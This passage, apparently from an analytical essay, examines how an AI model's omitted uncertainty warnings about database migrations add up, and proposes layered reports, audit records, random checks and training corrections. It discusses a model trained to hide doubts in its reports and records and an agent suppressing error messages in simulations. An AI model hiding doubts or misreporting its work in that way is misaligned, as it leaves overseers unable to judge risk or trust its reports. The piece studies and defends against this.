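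|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 hours | 1% | −4.8 hours |
| 25 | 5 hours | 22% | 0 |
| 100 | 20 hours | 63% | 15 hours |

The engineer would have taken the snapshot if someone had added up the risks. A hundred separate warnings would have supplied the numbers, but in a very distracting form. One sentence would have been better: "None of these migrations has more than a 1% risk, but we expect about one of the hundred to be irreversible." If ten engineers approved ten migrations each, each would see an expected loss of only 2 hours, too little to justify the snapshot. The total therefore has to go to someone responsible for all hundred.

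Whether the failures are independent doesn't affect the expected loss, but it does affect the chance of a very large one. If all the migrations relied on the same backup, and that backup had a 1% chance of being unusable, the expected loss would still be 20 hours, but the team would face a 1% chance of losing 2,000 hours at once. A model that reviews each migration separately would report nothing in either case.

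### Keeping track of what the model leaves out

Layered reports are the easiest remedy to add. The engineer first sees the doubts above the threshold, then one line giving the number of omitted doubts and their total expected loss, and can open the full list. Emmons and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose that future assistants could reveal when they interfere and let users override the interference, though they didn't test this. Because the reader can still open everything, a layered report loses whatever the teacher in the exam example gained by withholding. That loss seems small, because a model rarely knows its reader's κ. Many engineers probably won't open the list, so the summary line has to be useful by itself.

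A full record of the omitted doubts would let the team later compare omissions with outcomes and add up risks across engineers. It should contain each doubt, its estimated probability and the threshold in force at the time. But if the same model writes both the report and the record, training that taught it to hide a doubt in the report may also have taught it to hide that doubt in the record. Separate software that samples several reports and counts their disagreements would be harder to mislead, although it would still miss errors that every sample repeats.

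Random checks of the database can catch those errors. If a team checks 59 randomly chosen migrations that had no warning and finds all of them reversible, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such migrations are irreversible. The same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 checks, again with every migration reversible. At an hour each, 59 checks are practical for a team that runs a thousand migrations a year, but not for one that runs sixty. The result is an average, so a few migrations with a 30% risk could go unnoticed among many safe ones. The team could check more often where the sampled reports disagree.

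Checks can also remove the reward for hiding doubts. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing thorough evaluations, in which people see everything, with easier ones in which they see only part. In the earlier example, leaving out the rollback warning improved the rating by 0.8 hours. If evaluators compare 5% of reports with the model's sampled answers, the penalty for a hidden warning must exceed 16 hours to outweigh that gain. If they check only whether the migration turned out to be reversible, they will find a fault in one in ten of the cases where a warning was hidden, and the penalty must exceed 160 hours.

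Lang and colleagues also tested a different correction, in which people still see only part of what happens but the training software accounts for what they can't see. It led to the best policy in three of four simple simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to people whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so their feedback couldn't train it not to suppress them. The simulations also gave the software the person's exact beliefs, which a developer would have to estimate.

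If the overseer sets the threshold for reporting uncertainty, someone who knows the stakes makes the value judgement, and the model's silence is easier to interpret. But an engineer may not count customers' losses, or may be in a hurry and raise the threshold just to see fewer warnings, so an organisation might reasonably limit how high it can be set.

A threshold for each doubt also ignores how small expected losses add up. Lowering it to 0.5% would produce a warning for each of the hundred migrations. The engineer could instead set a limit on the total expected loss from omitted doubts. With a limit of 5 hours, the software would warn the engineer after 25 migrations, and a snapshot at that point would save 10 hours on average over the remaining 75. If the software had the team's plan for a hundred migrations from the start, it could warn the engineer before the first one and save the full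 15 hours.
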